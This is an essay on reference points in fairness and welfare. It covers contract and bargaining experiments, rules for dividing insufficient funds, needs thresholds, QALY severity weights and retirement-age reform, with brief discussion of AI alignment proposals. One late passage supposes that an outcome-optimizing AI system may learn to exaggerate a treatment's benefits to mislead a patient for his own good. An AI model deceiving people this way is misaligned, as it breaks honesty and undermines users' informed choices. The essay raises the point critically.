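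Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory with students in Zurich. Each buyer offered either a rigid contract with a fixed price or a flexible one, which let the buyer later choose a price between a minimum and 140. Two sellers competed for the contract in an auction that set the rigid contract's price or the flexible contract's minimum. The seller's cost was then revealed to be 20 (with 80% probability) or 80. Finally, the seller chose between normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, and low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a seller who cared only about money would not choose it.

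When costs were low, sellers with rigid contracts received an average price of 40.7 and delivered normal quality 94% of the time. Sellers with flexible contracts received an average of 51.1 but delivered normal quality only 75% of the time. Most sellers had several contracts of each type, so the two groups were largely the same people. Rigid contracts allowed no trade when costs were high, but buyers still earned more from them overall, averaging 77.9 compared with 68.9 with flexible contracts.

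In another version of the experiment, a computer drew the prices at random from the earlier auction results, and low quality became significantly more common under rigid contracts too. Sellers with flexible contracts may have been punishing buyers who could have chosen a higher price and didn't, but that doesn't explain this result, because the buyers hadn't set these prices. The prices were also similar to those in the auction, so the sellers seem to have cared about how the price came about. Fehr and colleagues conclude that competition makes the terms of a contract seem legitimate.

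A system that relied on felt entitlement would rate the rigid contracts highly, because sellers rarely retaliated under them, even though sellers earned 20.4 and buyers 96.8 when costs were low. The sellers agreed to the price, which is some reason to treat it as all they were owed. But they agreed when twice as many units were for sale as buyers could buy, and people facing that much competition may accept terms unfair to them.

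### Claims that cannot all be met

Even valid claims can add up to more than is available. Ana, Ben and Chi are entitled to 180 points in total, but no option provides more than 175. Economists call this a claims problem, and the usual example is a bankrupt firm that can't repay all its creditors.

Suppose a fund has 200 left and owes Ana 100, Ben 200 and Chi 300. If nobody gets more than they are owed, the shortfalls add up to 400 however the fund divides the money, so minimising their sum doesn't settle which division to choose. Four well-known rules each lead to a different division.

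| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chi | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 200 |
| Constrained equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 233.3 |
| Talmud rule | 50 | 75 | 75 | 225 |

The minimax shortfall rule selects constrained equal losses. Equal losses would be 133.3 each, but Ana is owed only 100, so she gets nothing and the others lose 150 each. The rule treats a missing point as equally bad whoever misses it, so it gives no weight to the fact that Ana loses everything she was owed while Chi keeps half.

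Under the proportional rule, everyone gets a third of their claim, which is the same as minimising the largest percentage shortfall. Each dollar owed counts equally, whoever it is owed to. This seems fair for creditors who lent money on the same terms.

The constrained equal awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. It suits cases where people's equal standing matters more than the sizes of their claims.

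The Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, gives the fourth division for three widows whose husband promised them 100, 200 and 300 in their marriage contracts. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out a general rule behind it in 1985. If the fund can't cover half of the total claims, everyone is paid equally until they reach half of their own claim. Ana therefore stops at 50, and Ben and Chi split the other 150 equally. If the fund can cover more than half, the rule equalises losses instead, but nobody loses more than half of their claim.

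The rule can also be explained by what each pair of claimants disputes. Ana and Ben receive 125 between them. Ana claims only 100, so she concedes 25 to Ben, who claims the full 125. They split the disputed 100 equally, so Ana gets 50 and Ben gets 75. The same reasoning gives the right division for every other pair.

The minimax rule's harshness to small claims depends on how much is missing. With 500 to divide, each person loses 33.3 under both the minimax rule and the Talmud rule. A fund could also rank the claims and pay the highest-ranked in full first. The Canadian respondents treated a firm's profit roughly this way when its costs rose.

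Gächter and Riedl studied how people divide a budget that is too small to cover their claims. They paired 90 students in Vienna as department heads of an imaginary firm with a salary budget of 2,490 points. In each pair, the student who did better in a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points, and the other got a claim to 830. In nearly all cases the budget then shrank to 2,050, and the pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division. If they failed, both got nothing.

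For these claims, equal losses and the Talmud rule both give the winner 70% of the money, the proportional rule gives 67%, and constrained equal awards gives 60%. An equal split would give the loser 1,025 points, more than he was due before the cut.

When the students were asked privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, they gave the winner 62.8% on average, and their most common answer was the proportional split of 67%. The pairs that reached agreement gave the winner 60.5% on average, and 67% was again the most common share. Only 11% of agreements were equal splits, although people in similar experiments without prior claims almost always divide the money equally. The claims clearly influenced the students despite no longer having any legal force, and Gächter and Riedl call this a "moral property right". The results don't particularly support equalising losses, but the rules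 differ too little in this case for the experiment to distinguish between them.

### Disputed, inflated and missing claims

People often disagree about who is entitled to what, and Kahneman and colleagues point out that this can happen even when they share the same principles. For example, if competitors raise their wages, a worker may judge her pay by the new market rate while her employer judges it by what he paid her last year.

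A designer can check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose it is unclear whether Chi's contract for 70 is valid. Under R, the largest shortfall is 10 if the contract is invalid and 20 if it is valid, while under S it is 15 either way. A designer who wants to avoid the worst result would choose S. This method becomes less useful when there are many competing views, and a court or an arbitrator then has to decide which claims count.

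Another objection is that people overestimate what they are owed. Hart and Moore assume an extreme version, in which everyone feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. The students in Vienna were more moderate. Winners thought a fair arbitrator would give the winner 64.0%, and losers said 61.6%. But in 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares the two students considered fair for themselves added up to more than the whole budget. Among pairs that reached agreement, those with incompatible views took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for the others.

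Their first offers were much further apart. Winners who made an opening offer asked for 71.6%, though they considered 66.7% fair, and losers offered the winner 52.4%, though they considered 61.1% fair. Most of the gap between these offers therefore came from bargaining. People may answer fairly honestly when asked what a neutral arbitrator would decide, but probably not if they know their answers will determine their own share.

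The choice of division rule affects how much people gain by exaggerating. If Ana gets the fund to accept a claim of 300 instead of 100, her payment rises from 0 to 100 under equal losses, from 33.3 to 75 under the proportional rule and from 50 to 66.7 under the Talmud rule, but stays at 66.7 under equal awards. In this example, exaggeration gains her the most under equal losses, which is the minimax shortfall rule, so that rule depends heavily on a reliable way to verify claims.

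Under some rules, the division also depends on who counts as one stakeholder. If Ana and Ben register as a single household with a claim of 300, the equal-losses rule gives them 100 in total, compared with 50 if they register separately. The equal-awards rule gives them 100 as a household and 133.3 separately. The proportional rule gives them 100 in both cases.

The most serious objection is that people without a recognised claim can never have a shortfall. If the law gives Ben no claim, his r is 0. With Ana and Chi still entitled to 60, the largest shortfall is 0 under P and Q, 10 under R and 5 under S, so the rule selects P or Q, and Ben gets 30 under either. This could happen to a carer without a contract or a migrant without a residence permit.

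Defenders of entitlements can reply that an entitlement doesn't need legal recognition. Ben may have a moral claim based on equal standing or, as some argue, on need. This answers the objection in principle, but a system that takes its data from contracts and statutes won't include such claims unless someone adds them.

### Norms that stakeholders negotiate

One proposal in AI alignment is to let stakeholders agree on what a system owes them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common practice of combining everyone's preferences into one objective, because preferences can adapt to oppressive conditions and can be morally unacceptable. It proposes that developers align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, and that all relevant stakeholders negotiate those standards. Different systems would then follow different standards,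 rather than one system serving the combined preferences of humanity.

Such standards could serve as reference points. Stakeholders might agree, for instance, that a clinic's booking system owes every patient an appointment within three weeks. A patient who waits five weeks then has a shortfall of two weeks. The standard stays the same whatever patients expect or say they expect. The system also only needs to compare waiting times, which is much easier than comparing how well people's lives are going.

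Using entitlements as the reference point would change what developers ask human raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods confuse judgments about a particular norm with people's overall preferences. A rater asked which of two answers she prefers may choose the more pleasant one. If she is instead asked which answer gives a patient the information the patient is owed, her choice is better evidence about entitlements.

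Agreed norms can still conflict, as when the clinic can't see everyone within three weeks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to existing formal logics for working out which duties follow from a set of norms, and which arguments someone can consistently accept together. These logics may produce several defensible sets of conclusions, and the researchers suggest that a system may need to keep them all to avoid dogmatism. The system could then test each option against every set, as the designer did with Chi's disputed contract. Combining these logics with machine learning is still mostly a research plan in their paper.

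Negotiation also has the weakness that Buchanan's critics found in agreement, because people who can do without a deal get better terms and people who aren't invited are left out. It doesn't remove scarcity either. The models surveyed in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) imply that no single objective can satisfy all stakeholders at once, so the negotiators also need a rule for claims that can't all be met.

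Stakeholders who already know their claims are unlikely to agree on a rule. In the example with 200 to divide, Ana does best under equal awards, Ben under the Talmud rule and Chi under equal losses. If they vote on each pair of rules, the Talmud rule beats every other rule by two votes to one, and equal losses, the minimax choice, loses every vote by the same margin. But a group with more large claimants could vote the other way. Choosing the rule before anyone knows the size of their claim would prevent self-interested voting, though this is hardly possible for a service that already has users.

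## Needs as the reference point

Needs don't depend on legal recognition or bargaining power. Even if the law gives Ben no claim, he needs 45 points, so a rule that measures shortfall from needs won't leave him at 30. But the designer has to know what each person needs, and people disagree about needs almost as much as about entitlements.

### What makes something a need

People say they "need" almost anything that serves a purpose. An arsonist needs a match, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. The philosopher Brian Barry concluded that only the purpose behind a need matters. David Wiggins replied in "Claims of Need" that some needs have a built-in purpose, because they are for things a person must have to avoid harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes, for example, that it would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean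 diaper for.

According to Colton's (2023) summary in *To Have a Need*, Wiggins's test is roughly that a person needs something if she has it in every realistic future in which she is unharmed. A future isn't realistic if it is technically or economically out of reach, or if it requires wrongdoing such as theft. If Ben has type 1 diabetes, he takes insulin in every realistic future in which he stays well, so he needs insulin even if he doesn't want it. He doesn't need a particular brand if another works just as well. Wiggins gives most weight to needs where the harm is grave and the person can neither adapt to going without nor use a substitute.

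Colton thinks the idea of avoiding harm is too narrow, because people also need protection from risks. Drivers need seat belts, even though most who go without one arrive unharmed. A system that measures only actual outcomes would record no shortfall for an unvaccinated patient who happened to stay well. To avoid this, it could measure the outcome each person can expect while still at risk.

In "Necessity and Desire" (1984), Harry Frankfurt asks whether a person could escape the harm of going without something by changing what she wants. A sick person can't, because she needs medicine whatever she wants. An addict can't either, because he can't give up his craving. A collector who needs one more stamp to complete a set could stop caring about the set, so his need has no more moral force than any other desire. This makes needs a more stable standard than hopes, which can shrink to fit what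 seems attainable.

Some philosophers have turned these definitions into lists. David Braybrooke asks what people require to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers, and his list includes food, rest, education, companionship and freedom from harassment. Len Doyal and Ian Gough start from physical health and the mental ability to make choices, then derive more specific needs that social scientists can measure, such as clean water and safe housing. What meets a need can differ between places, as when people who all need protection from disease require mosquito nets only in some regions.

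### Scholars who prefer a library

James Griffin gives an example in which what people need differs from what they want. A group of scholars could have either exercise equipment, which would improve their health, or an extension to their library, which they would much rather have. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that others must give them the equipment.

The rule's choice depends on what r measures. Suppose a scholar has 40 points of health and needs 45. The equipment would raise her health to 45 and her overall welfare from 70 to 75. The library would leave her health at 40 but raise her overall welfare to 80. If r is 45 points of health, the rule chooses the equipment. If r is 45 points of overall welfare, she has no shortfall either way, and the system can give her the library.

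Griffin's example is persuasive partly because the scholars' health problem is mild and they are the only people affected. The case is different when someone asks others for help. T. M. Scanlon argued in "Preference and Urgency" (1975) that a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god has a weaker claim to help with the monument than to help with getting food. A system that serves many people could therefore let the scholars spend their own share on the library, but still give hunger priority over monuments when it divides a common budget.

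### Having enough

Frankfurt later argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether some have more than others. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), he imagines ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units are available. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but eight can survive if they get five units each and the other two get none.

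This example is a problem for the minimax shortfall rule. If the system measures shortfall in units of the resource, the largest shortfall is 1 with equal shares and 5 if two people get nothing, so the rule chooses equal shares and everyone dies. If the system measures shortfall in welfare instead, four units are worth no more than none, so the rule no longer favours equal shares. But somebody dies under either division, so the largest shortfall is the same, and the designer needs a further rule to prefer two deaths to ten.

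Roger Crisp defended a related view in "Equality, Priority, and Compassion" (2003). He gives absolute priority to people below a threshold, and among them a benefit matters more the worse off its recipients are. Above the threshold, he sees no reason to favour the rich over the even richer.

Paula Casal objects in "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007) that such views ignore inequality above the threshold. Suppose one option gives Ana 100, Ben 50 and Chi 60, and another gives each of them 70. Both provide 210 points in total and meet everyone's needs, so a rule based on needs ranks them equally. Most people would want some reason to choose the second. The economist Amartya Sen similarly feared that concentrating on minimum requirements in development policy would weaken opposition to inequality in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that meeting everyone's basic needs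 may itself require redistribution from rich to poor. What counts as a minimally decent life also depends partly on how well others in the same society live. These replies only partly meet the objection, since a society that had met every need could still be very unequal. A designer who cares about that inequality has to add another standard above the needs floor.

Another objection is that a small change in the threshold can reverse priorities. Suppose Chi has 54 points and Ana has 56, and the system can give either 1 point to Chi or 20 to Ana. With a threshold of 55 and absolute priority for anyone below it, Chi gets the point. With a threshold of 53, neither is in need, and giving Ana 20 points looks much better. A small change also matters in the main example. If Ben's need is 51 instead of 45, his shortfall under S is 6, while the largest shortfall under R is still Chi's 5, so the rule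 selects R instead of S.

Absolute priority causes much of this problem. Chi is at 54 points, only 1 point short. A system that weighed this gap against Ana's 20 points could reach the same decision with either threshold.

### Counting people or measuring gaps

Economists who measure poverty also have to decide how much the depth of a shortfall matters. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a widely used family of measures in 1984. In the notation used here, with the same r for everyone,

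P = average of (shortfall / r)^α,

where the average covers the whole population, and people at or above r count as zero. The exponent α (alpha) sets the importance of deep poverty. With α at 0, each person below the line counts as 1, so P is simply the share of people who are poor. With α at 1, P is the average proportional gap. With α at 2, a gap twice as large counts four times as much.

A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows the difference. Two people each need 2,000 kilocalories a day. One has 1,000 and the other 1,500, and there are 600 more to share.

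| Extra food for the hungrier and the less hungry person | Gaps that remain | P with α = 0 | P with α = 1 | P with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 500 | 900 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.101 |
| 400 and 200 | 600 and 300 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.056 |
| 550 and 50 | 450 and 450 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.051 |

Counting the poor favours the first division, because it brings one person up to the line. A government judged by this number has a reason to help people just below the line and ignore those far below it. The average gap is the same for all three divisions. The second division leaves the hungrier person twice as far short as the other, although it may sound fair because it is proportional to the original gaps. Squaring the gaps favours the third division, which leaves both people equally far short.

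The higher α is, the more weight P gives to the largest gap. If one option has a smaller largest gap than all the others, minimising P with a very large α selects that option, as the minimax shortfall rule does. The minimax rule is therefore the limiting case of this family, and a designer who finds it too strict can choose a moderate α.

### Healthy years lost

Health services in England, Norway and the Netherlands use shortfalls to decide how much to pay for treatments. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in poor health counts for less. Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs that patients lose to a disease under current care. Proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of the QALYs they would have had left without the disease.

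Absolute and proportional shortfall can rank patients in opposite orders. A patient whose disease cuts 40 expected healthy years to 10 loses 30 years, or 75%. A patient whose disease cuts 6 expected healthy years to 0.6 loses 5.4 years, or 90%. The first patient's shortfall is larger in absolute terms but smaller in proportional terms. Absolute shortfall tends to favour the young, because they have more years to lose.

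Norway uses absolute shortfall. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Submission guidelines For Single Technology Assessment of Medicinal Products* (2018, updated July 2026) set out the calculation for drug companies. The company takes the average age of patients when they start treatment, looks up how many QALYs an average person of that age has left, and subtracts the number that patients can expect with the current standard treatment. The trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology reports that Norway's informal limit ranged from 275,000 to 825,000 kroner per QALY, depending on severity. The limit had not changed since 2015, and the industry was expecting an adjustment. The range fits the weights that a working group led by Jon Magnussen had proposed, which rise from 1 for losses below 4 QALYs to 3 for losses of 20 or more.

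The Netherlands uses proportional shortfall. Its reference values are €20,000 per QALY for diseases that take up to about 40% of a patient's remaining healthy life, €50,000 for those that take about 41% to 70%, and €80,000 for those that take more.

England uses both measures. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what medicines the health service should fund, introduced severity weights in 2022. It multiplies the QALYs gained from a treatment by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of their remaining total, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%. If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies (Wailoo, *Technical Support Document 23*). Following a government decision, NICE adopted a higher standard limit of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in 2026. With a weight of 1.7, the limit becomes £42,500 to £59,500 per unweighted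 QALY.

England also discounts future QALYs before measuring the shortfall (Wailoo, 2024, *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals*). Suppose all the years in both cases are in full health. At NICE's usual rate of 3.5% a year, the first patient loses about 13 QALYs, or 61%, and the second about 4.8, or 89%.

| | 40 years cut to 10 | 6 years cut to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway: limit under the proposed weights | 825,000 kroner | 385,000 kroner |
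| Netherlands: limit, without discounting | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| England: weight with discounting | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| England: weight without discounting | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Only Norway's system gives the two patients different priority. The Dutch and English systems treat them alike because each puts both in the same broad band, although the English result depends on discounting.

In all these systems, r is what an average person of the same age can expect, so it is closer to a prediction than to a need. A 90-year-old has a low r because most people of that age don't have long to live, even if dying this year would harm her greatly. If a health service neglected everybody, r would fall along with patients' outcomes. Norway's r also changed in September 2025 without any change in people's health, because the country adopted new values for describing quality of life. *Impact of transitioning to newer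 utility on sex-specific quality-adjusted life expectancy* calculates how this alters measured shortfalls.

Magnussen's group considered also counting the healthy years that patients had already lost, which the Norwegian government summary of the group's report calls absolute shortfall from birth. Suppose two 40-year-olds both stand to lose 30 healthy years, but one has already lost 15 to a childhood illness. Their shortfalls are equal under Norway's present rule but would be 30 and 45 if measured from birth. Measuring from birth is better for comparing whole lives, but it can give a patient priority for a harm that no treatment can now repair.

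### Experiments on dividing by need

To test whether people divide things according to need, Bauer, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Need, Equity, and Accountability*, asked German adults to divide firewood between two imaginary people. In some versions, one person needed more wood to keep warm, and in others, one had chopped less. Participants gave less to people who were responsible for their own disadvantage. But even when the needier person was responsible, they gave her more than her share of the work would have earned. Need therefore had some influence of its own, though it did not replace the idea that people should get what they have earned.

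Weiß, Bauer and Traub studied the threshold more directly in *Needs as Reference Points* (2017). Their participants rated how just it was for people in need of housing to receive different amounts. Ratings rose as people got closer to having enough and kept rising, but more slowly, above that point. Far below the threshold, extra housing made little difference to the ratings.

This pattern conflicts with squaring the gaps, which gives most weight to improvements for people furthest below the threshold. It fits an α below 1, where an improvement counts for more the closer it brings someone to having enough. That would be a poor guide for a system, because it favours people just below the threshold over those who are worst off. Participants may have meant only that a slightly less terrible situation is still very unjust, which is consistent with wanting to help the worst-off person first.

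### Asking people what they need

The simplest way to find out what people need is to ask them. In *The Poverty Line*, Goedhart, Halberstadt and colleagues (1977) asked Dutch households for the lowest income on which they could make ends meet. Households with higher incomes named higher minimums, although the minimum rose less than in proportion to income. For decades, the polling company Gallup asked Americans how much a family of four needed to get along, and the answers also rose as the country became richer.

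To see how this affects shortfalls, suppose that a household with a monthly income of y euros says it needs 40 times the square root of y.

| Income | Stated need | Shortfall from stated need | Shortfall from a common line of €1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €900 | €1,200 | €300 | €700 |
| €1,600 | €1,600 | €0 | €0 |
| €3,600 | €2,400 | €0 | €0 |

Goedhart and colleagues set the poverty line at the income where a household's stated minimum equals its actual income, which is €1,600 here. They reasoned that people at this level know best what it takes to get by. Using each household's own answer as r instead would reduce the poorest household's shortfall from €700 to €300. If the richest household's income then fell to €1,800, it would be €600 short of its earlier answer, and a minimax rule would help it before the household with €900.

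This is probably partly because people describe what they are used to and expect to keep. A household with €3,600 may include its car and its large flat in what it needs, because it can't easily imagine living without them. Its answer then measures expectations rather than needs. But some of the difference could reflect real differences in need. People who live in expensive cities often have both higher incomes and higher rents, and people with more children may work more because they need more money. A survey of stated minimums can't separate these causes unless it also records such circumstances.

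Questions about specific harms are less prone to this problem. A system could ask whether someone skipped meals last month because they lacked money, or left a prescription uncollected. People can still lie, but the designer decides what counts as a minimum, which leads to the next objection.

### Who decides, and where the line goes

Critics of need-based distribution say that it lets outsiders decide what is good for people, who usually know more about their own lives. An official may think that Ben needs a hot meal every day when he would rather have help with his heating. Similarly, the scholars in James Griffin's example would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment for their health. Need-based distribution may also make people depend on others, which Adam Smith thought corrupts the mind.

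Defenders reply that the idea of need doesn't require officials to decide alone. Braybrooke, like Doyal and Gough, wants the people concerned to help decide what counts as a need. A system can also offer something without forcing anyone to accept it. If Ben turns down the meals, the system can respect his refusal and still record that they would have met his need. This works less well for goods that everyone must share. A village with clean water has no reason to keep its polluted well open just to give people a choice.

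The right threshold is harder to determine. Elizabeth Anscombe thought people need whatever they require to flourish. David Miller sets the threshold at a minimally decent life in the person's own society, which makes literacy a need in any technologically advanced country. Colton thinks the threshold in the ordinary idea of need lies between a merely decent life and a very good one, but admits he knows of no arguments that settle the matter.

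An institution can set cut-offs for severity without settling where they should lie, as NICE has done in England. It chose the cut-offs for its severity weights so that the average weight across its decisions would match the average under its previous rule, which favoured treatments at the end of life. Their position therefore depends largely on the old rule. In a paper for its board, NICE reports that the two averages have been very similar, and says that it would investigate if the average fell below 1.10 for two consecutive quarters. The Office of Health Economics' *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* found that people give priority to patients at a substantially lower level of severity than NICE does.

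A designer can at least test whether the exact threshold matters. In the main example, if the other needs stay the same, S is best for any value of Ben's need from 45 to 49. At 50, S ties with R, and above that R is better. A rough estimate is therefore enough if Ben's need is clearly below 50. If it could be 48 or 53, the designer has to get better information about Ben or find someone with the authority to decide.

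### Needs that cost too much to meet

Medical needs have no obvious upper limit, because researchers keep finding new treatments. In *Norge sier nei til medisin på grunn av prisen* (Funderud, 2026), a Norwegian news report, Inger Lise Bråthen describes living with the lung disease COPD. Norway had refused to fund the drug Dupixent for COPD because of its price, although neighbouring countries had approved it. For her, a slight improvement in quality of life would mean "a whole ocean". The drug's price doesn't reduce her need, but money spent on it can't be spent on other patients. Such refusals are fairly common. According to *Appraising Drugs Based on Cost-effectiveness and Severity of Disease*, Norway covered 138 of the 188 drugs it appraised for specialist care between 2014 and 2019.

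In *Needs as claims*, Spicker treats needs as claims on services, so that the main conflicts are between competing claims rather than rival definitions. The minimax rule handles some of these conflicts badly. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi each need 45 points and have 25, 10 and 25. The system can either raise Ben to 11 or raise both Ana and Chi to 45. The largest shortfall is 34 if it helps Ben and 35 if it helps the others, so under the rule it must give Ben 1 point and leave Ana and Chi each 20 points short.

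Adding up the shortfalls avoids this result, since they total 74 if the system helps Ben and 35 if it helps Ana and Chi. But a simple sum favours people who are easy to help and may never help Ben. As a compromise, Crisp suggested in 2002 giving more weight to people with greater needs. If one person lacks 1,000 kilocalories and another 500, reducing the first gap by 100 counts as much as reducing the second by 200. Enough small benefits can still outweigh a large one, so curing many headaches could take priority over a kidney transplant. Crisp therefore excludes trivial needs until the system has dealt with serious ones, which again requires a threshold.

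NICE's weights are a compromise of this kind. Even the most severe condition counts only 1.7 times as much as a mild one, so a treatment can still be too expensive to approve, however badly patients need it. This is less generous to the worst-off than the minimax rule, but it specifies what the service will do when it can't meet every need, and it prevents one patient from using up the whole budget.

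### An objective floor for AI systems

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar idea to AI alignment. They argue that developers should not train AI systems to match people's combined preferences, because those preferences can favour false beliefs, corruption or discrimination. They want a floor that preferences can't override. The system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and it may do so only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above this floor, it can adapt to different cultures and values.

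This floor limits how the system behaves but doesn't list what people must have. It resembles a needs standard because success under both depends on something other than approval. Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge medical advice by patients' health, not by whether patients liked the advice. But they leave open which outcome matters when people legitimately disagree, such as about whether education should improve earnings or independence. A designer who wants to protect needs would have to add them to the floor.

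Kazeev and Phan reject the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that stakeholders negotiate the standards, because people with harmful values could write those values into the agreement. Critics can reply that the floor also reflects a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a tradition, but argue that each part can be tested externally. Accuracy, for example, depends on the facts, not on what a population prefers. Needs can only partly be tested this way. Doctors can check whether Ben's diet will make him ill, but no measurement shows how ill he has to be before the harm counts as serious.

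The proposal also identifies a danger for any system that aims at outcomes. People who are overconfident about a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, so a system that tries to improve their health may learn to exaggerate the treatment's benefits. A system that minimised shortfalls from needs would have the same incentive to mislead Ben for his own good. Kazeev and Phan therefore rule out dishonesty even when it would improve outcomes. The system may choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor would, but it may not tell Ben that the treatment works better than it does.

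## Whether lowering a reference point makes anyone better off

Exaggerating a treatment's benefits to Ben might at least improve his health. Lowering someone's expectations can make the person less dissatisfied even if nothing else changes. Suppose Ana expects 80 and gets 60. With η at 1 and λ at 2, her gain-loss utility is

60 − 2 × 20 = 20.

If she had expected only 60, her score would be 60, three times as high, although her income, home and health are the same in both cases. If she had expected 40, she would have felt a gain of 20, and her score would be 80.

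If the reference point r is an entitlement, changing Ana's hopes doesn't change what others owe her. It is harder to say whether she is better off when her outcome is the same but she no longer feels a loss.

### Direct and behavioural effects

Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, make the answer depend on a moral judgment, which they write as π (pi):

welfare = value of what the person has + π × value of the gain or loss.

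Whether lowering Ana's expectation from 80 to 60 makes her better off depends on whether her feeling of loss reflects a genuine preference. If it does, π is 1, and her welfare rises from 20 to 60. If the feeling is a bias that a planner should ignore, π is 0, and her welfare is 60 either way.

Ana's outcome is fixed, but people often act differently when their reference point changes. Reck and Seibold therefore separate the direct effect, which is the change in how someone feels about an unchanged outcome, from the behavioural effect, which comes from the different choices they make.

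Suppose a worker would do best to retire at 66 but retires at 65, because 65 is the "normal" retirement age and working past it feels like losing a year of leisure. If the government raises the normal age to 66, she no longer feels this loss and retires at 66. If her aversion to the loss was a bias, her gain comes from changing when she retires.

Someone who already works until 66 gains only if loss aversion is a genuine preference. She would make the same choice, but it would no longer feel like a loss. Small changes in behaviour don't matter on this view, because people were already making the best choice given their feelings.

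Reck and Seibold show that the two effects normally point in the same direction. Whether loss aversion is a bias then affects which effect counts and how large it is, but not whether changing the reference point helps or harms. This can fail if each further unit of loss matters less than the one before. Someone very far below her reference point may then stop trying to reach it. If loss aversion is a bias, raising her reference point further can therefore improve her choices.

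Whether a lower reference point helps or harms people depends on how they compare what they get with it. It helps if the comparison makes them want more of something than they otherwise would, as loss aversion does. But suppose Ben values anything above his expectation at half its worth. If he expects 30 and gets 55, he values the 55 at 30 + 12.5 = 42.5. If this discounting is a genuine preference, raising his expectation to 55 would make him better off by 12.5.

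Reck and Seibold made a broader claim in earlier drafts of the paper. In one, they wrote that lowering reference points "generally improves welfare", unless other biases or effects on third parties outweigh the benefit. In the 2022 draft, they wrote that it does so "robustly" in a simple model of loss aversion. In the published abstract, they say instead that the direction of the effect depends on the form of the comparison.

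People's choices can't always reveal that form. In their appendix, Reck and Seibold show that a model in which people feel both gains and losses can, with suitable parameters, predict the same choices as one in which they feel only losses. For Ana, the first model is the gain-loss formula used above, and the second drops that formula's −ηr term, leaving 2u minus the shortfall.

| Ana's expectation | Score with gains and losses | Score with losses only |
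|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 40 | 80 | 120 |

Lowering her expectation from 80 to 60 is worth 40 points in the first model and 20 in the second. Lowering it further to 40 is worth another 20 points in the first model and nothing in the second. If people do feel gains and this is a genuine preference, a lower reference point is always better, so there is no best one. A planner who took this literally would try to make everyone expect as little as possible. Few people would accept that, which is a reason to doubt that a gain-loss score measures everything that matters to someone's welfare.

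### Retirement ages in Germany

Reck and Seibold apply their theory to German workers, many of whom retire exactly at the normal age without any financial reason to. They simulate raising this age from 65 to 66, which lowers the reference point for leisure, and compare the result with increasing the pension bonus for late retirement from 6% to 10.44% a year. Either reform would raise the average retirement age by about four and a half months. The table gives figures in euros per worker, taken from their appendix and their 2025 slides.

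| | If loss aversion is a bias | If it is a genuine preference |
|---|---|---|
| Higher retirement age: public finances | +10,017 | +10,017 |
| Higher retirement age: workers | −2,379 | −1,268 |
| Higher retirement age: total | +7,638 | +8,749 |
| Larger bonus: total | about +8,200 | about −500 |

Raising the retirement age has a positive total effect whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference, whereas the effect of a larger bonus depends on which it is. But workers lose on average from the higher retirement age, because the simulated reform also delays full pension benefits. The total is positive only because the state collects more contributions and pays out less. Without the cut in benefits, workers would gain €1,280 if loss aversion is a bias and €2,391 if it is a preference.

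The new reference point reduces workers' felt loss by €7,946, but the extra work adds €6,835 to it, leaving a net relief of €1,111. That is less than half of the €2,379 that workers lose in leisure and income. A government that asked workers only how they felt about their retirement age could therefore mistake an overall loss for a gain.

These results apply to limited increases from the present normal age. Workers may also compare their income with what they would have had by working until the normal age, a second reference point that rises with that age. Reck and Seibold estimate that about 13% of the workers clustered at the normal age would otherwise have retired earlier, which suggests some loss aversion about income. When they include it, workers lose about €5,000 if loss aversion is a preference, even without a cut in benefits, and the total gain falls to about €2,700. Much stronger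 loss aversion about income could make the total negative.

A retirement age is also public, and workers can change their plans in response to it. The German results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a private message that lowers Ana's hopes but leaves her outcome at 60.

### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

Philosophers raise a different objection to relying on people's feelings. Jon Elster, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argue that people who have little may come to want little. Their arguments fit together as follows:

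1. People who can't get something often stop wanting it, because wanting it is painful.
2. A preference that has changed for this reason reflects what was available, not what would be good for the person.
3. Satisfying this preference therefore doesn't show that the person is doing well.
4. A measure of satisfaction will therefore rate some deprived people as better off than they are.
5. Public decisions should therefore rely on something else, such as what people are able to do and be.

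Elster's main example of the first step is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster describes only a psychological process. Sen and Nussbaum add a claim about how well someone's life is going. They are less concerned with sour grapes than with people who deny themselves things, as *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* points out in a discussion of young people who had rejected higher education. Sen and Nussbaum want to consider what people have reason to value as well as what they do value.

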